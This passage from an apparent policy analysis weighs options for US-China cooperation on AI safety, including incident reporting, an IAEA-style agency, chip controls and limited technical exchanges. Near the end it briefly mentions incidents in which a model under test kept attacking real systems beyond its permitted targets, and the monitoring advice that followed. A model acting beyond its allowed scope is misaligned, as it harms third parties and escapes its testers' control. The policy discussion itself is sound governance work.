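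Nuclear safety provides a close precedent. In 1990 the IAEA and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced a scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. It covers only civil uses and does not rate deliberate attacks. Governments rate their own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the accident and to 7 after a month. A scale for AI would also need to allow corrections, and governments would have to treat them as normal.

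A reporting standard does better on the four questions than an alert. It can define incidents by what an AI system did, so negotiators need not agree on which systems are civil, and a defence ministry could use the same definitions privately. Governments would share very little of military value while writing the standard, but completed reports could reveal over time which laboratories test for what, so the form should require few details. Both governments would already have the text, so they could still use it in a crisis even if officials had stopped meeting.

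The main weakness is that each government would rely on its own companies to report honestly, and no foreign instrument would detect most omissions. Negotiators might also shape the definition of a reportable event to protect their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, and a government with active hackers might insist on a definition that excluded anything its agencies did. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which at least makes it harder to redefine an embarrassing one afterwards.

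### An IAEA for AI, and Chips for Peace

More ambitious proposals would copy the institutions that govern nuclear power. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need an international body like the IAEA. Supporters generally want such a body to set safety standards, do technical research, promote safe uses and inspect developers. Hatz found that most analyses also stressed the limits of the model. Critics pointed out that AI changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, and that there has been no shared experience of AI's dangers like the bombing of Hiroshima.

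The most basic difference is that inspectors could not detect the theft of a model's weights by counting. Nuclear inspectors have less plutonium to count after a theft, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place.

The politics would differ too. If an AI agency followed the NPT in exempting the leading powers from compulsory inspection, it would exempt the United States and China, each of which worries most about the other's systems. If the agency did inspect them, its final step would be to report them to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

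Chips are easier to count than model weights, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace bargain to chips. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that don't join.

Baker, also cited in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement may be no harder than it was for some past nuclear agreements, if the checks focus on chips and engineers develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips but list some limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder to detect than uranium. Once someone releases a model's weights, others can run it without the large number of chips needed to train it.

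The number of chips that matters would also keep changing, unlike the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips for a year, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. It would fall to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting smaller data centres. Even with an exact count, it would not know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or select targets.

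China would probably see Chips for Peace as the export controls it already opposes. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and shared an interest in stopping others from getting them. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but neither accepts a permanent lead by the other in AI. An offer of advanced chips in return for inspection would be closer to Eisenhower's original bargain. When Washington agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, it asked for a share of the revenue, not inspection.

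Hatz argues that these comparisons are useful even when nobody should copy the institution, because they help researchers find out what will not work. The nuclear accident agreements are a better model for AI safety than the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, since governments agreed to report accidents without having to prove that every reactor was peaceful.

### Limiting what AI does

The two political scientists who placed AI in the dead zone suggest that governments concentrate on behaviour instead of capability. A government might promise not to let AI agents attack hospitals or enter systems that control nuclear weapons. Other governments would watch for the effects of a breach and would not need to inspect the model, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

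The United States and China have tried such a rule for hacking, which is also in the dead zone. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. They did not limit hacking tools or ordinary spying. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions into American companies fall around that time, though the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement was easy to make because it needed no inspectors, but the victims had to prove who had attacked them and why.

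A rule about damage could avoid arguments about motive. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite, civil or military, is liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. After the Soviet military satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978, Moscow later paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI agents would make governments responsible for intrusions by agents run from their territory, whether or not the intrusions were deliberate. Investigators would still have to trace the agent, which is much harder than identifying a fallen satellite, and governments would probably insist on an exception for espionage.

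### Choosing topics instead of users

Governments can also choose which AI topics to discuss, regardless of who uses the technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that American and Chinese officials exchange good practice on cybersecurity threats, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures. The talks would exclude export controls, policy on openly released models, and access to American models. The paper recommends a modest exchange over a negotiated agreement, with both senior officials and technical experts in each delegation.

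As in the weather exchange of the 1960s, each government would choose what to send. This approach also suits AI because one model serves many users. American officials would assume that anything they told a Chinese laboratory might reach the Chinese army, and ask whether that would do much harm. They would not have to find out whether the laboratory works for the army.

Whether AI safety could be treated as a civil domain depends on how specific the shared information is. After its incidents, Anthropic advised checking every possible internet connection before a test, telling the model which systems it may attack, and monitoring the test as it runs. A rival can follow this advice without seeing anyone's models, and gains little military advantage from it. Sharing it resembles Washington's description of simple weapon locks to Moscow in 1962. A joint investigation into why a model kept attacking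 real systems would be riskier. Researchers would have to discuss how the developer trained the model, and the rival's engineers could learn to diagnose faults in their own military agents. American officials feared that Chinese rocket engineers had gained similar skills from the review of the 1996 launch failure.

Broad topics therefore need narrower limits. Misuse to make weapons is on MacCarthy and Schonander's list, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can involve secrets. Governments could share the kinds of request their models should refuse, but not the test questions and answers. Reliability is even harder to divide, because almost any method that makes a civil agent more dependable would also help a military one. The two governments could compare how they record failures without sharing how they fix them.

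Officials and scientists would have to enforce these limits themselves, as American space scientists did when they censored their own proposals to Moscow. They would need to know enough to notice when a general question about safety becomes a request for a training method. The excluded topics are also likely to cause trouble, because Beijing cares a great deal about chip controls and Chinese officials may be less willing to discuss AI safety if they can never discuss those controls in return.
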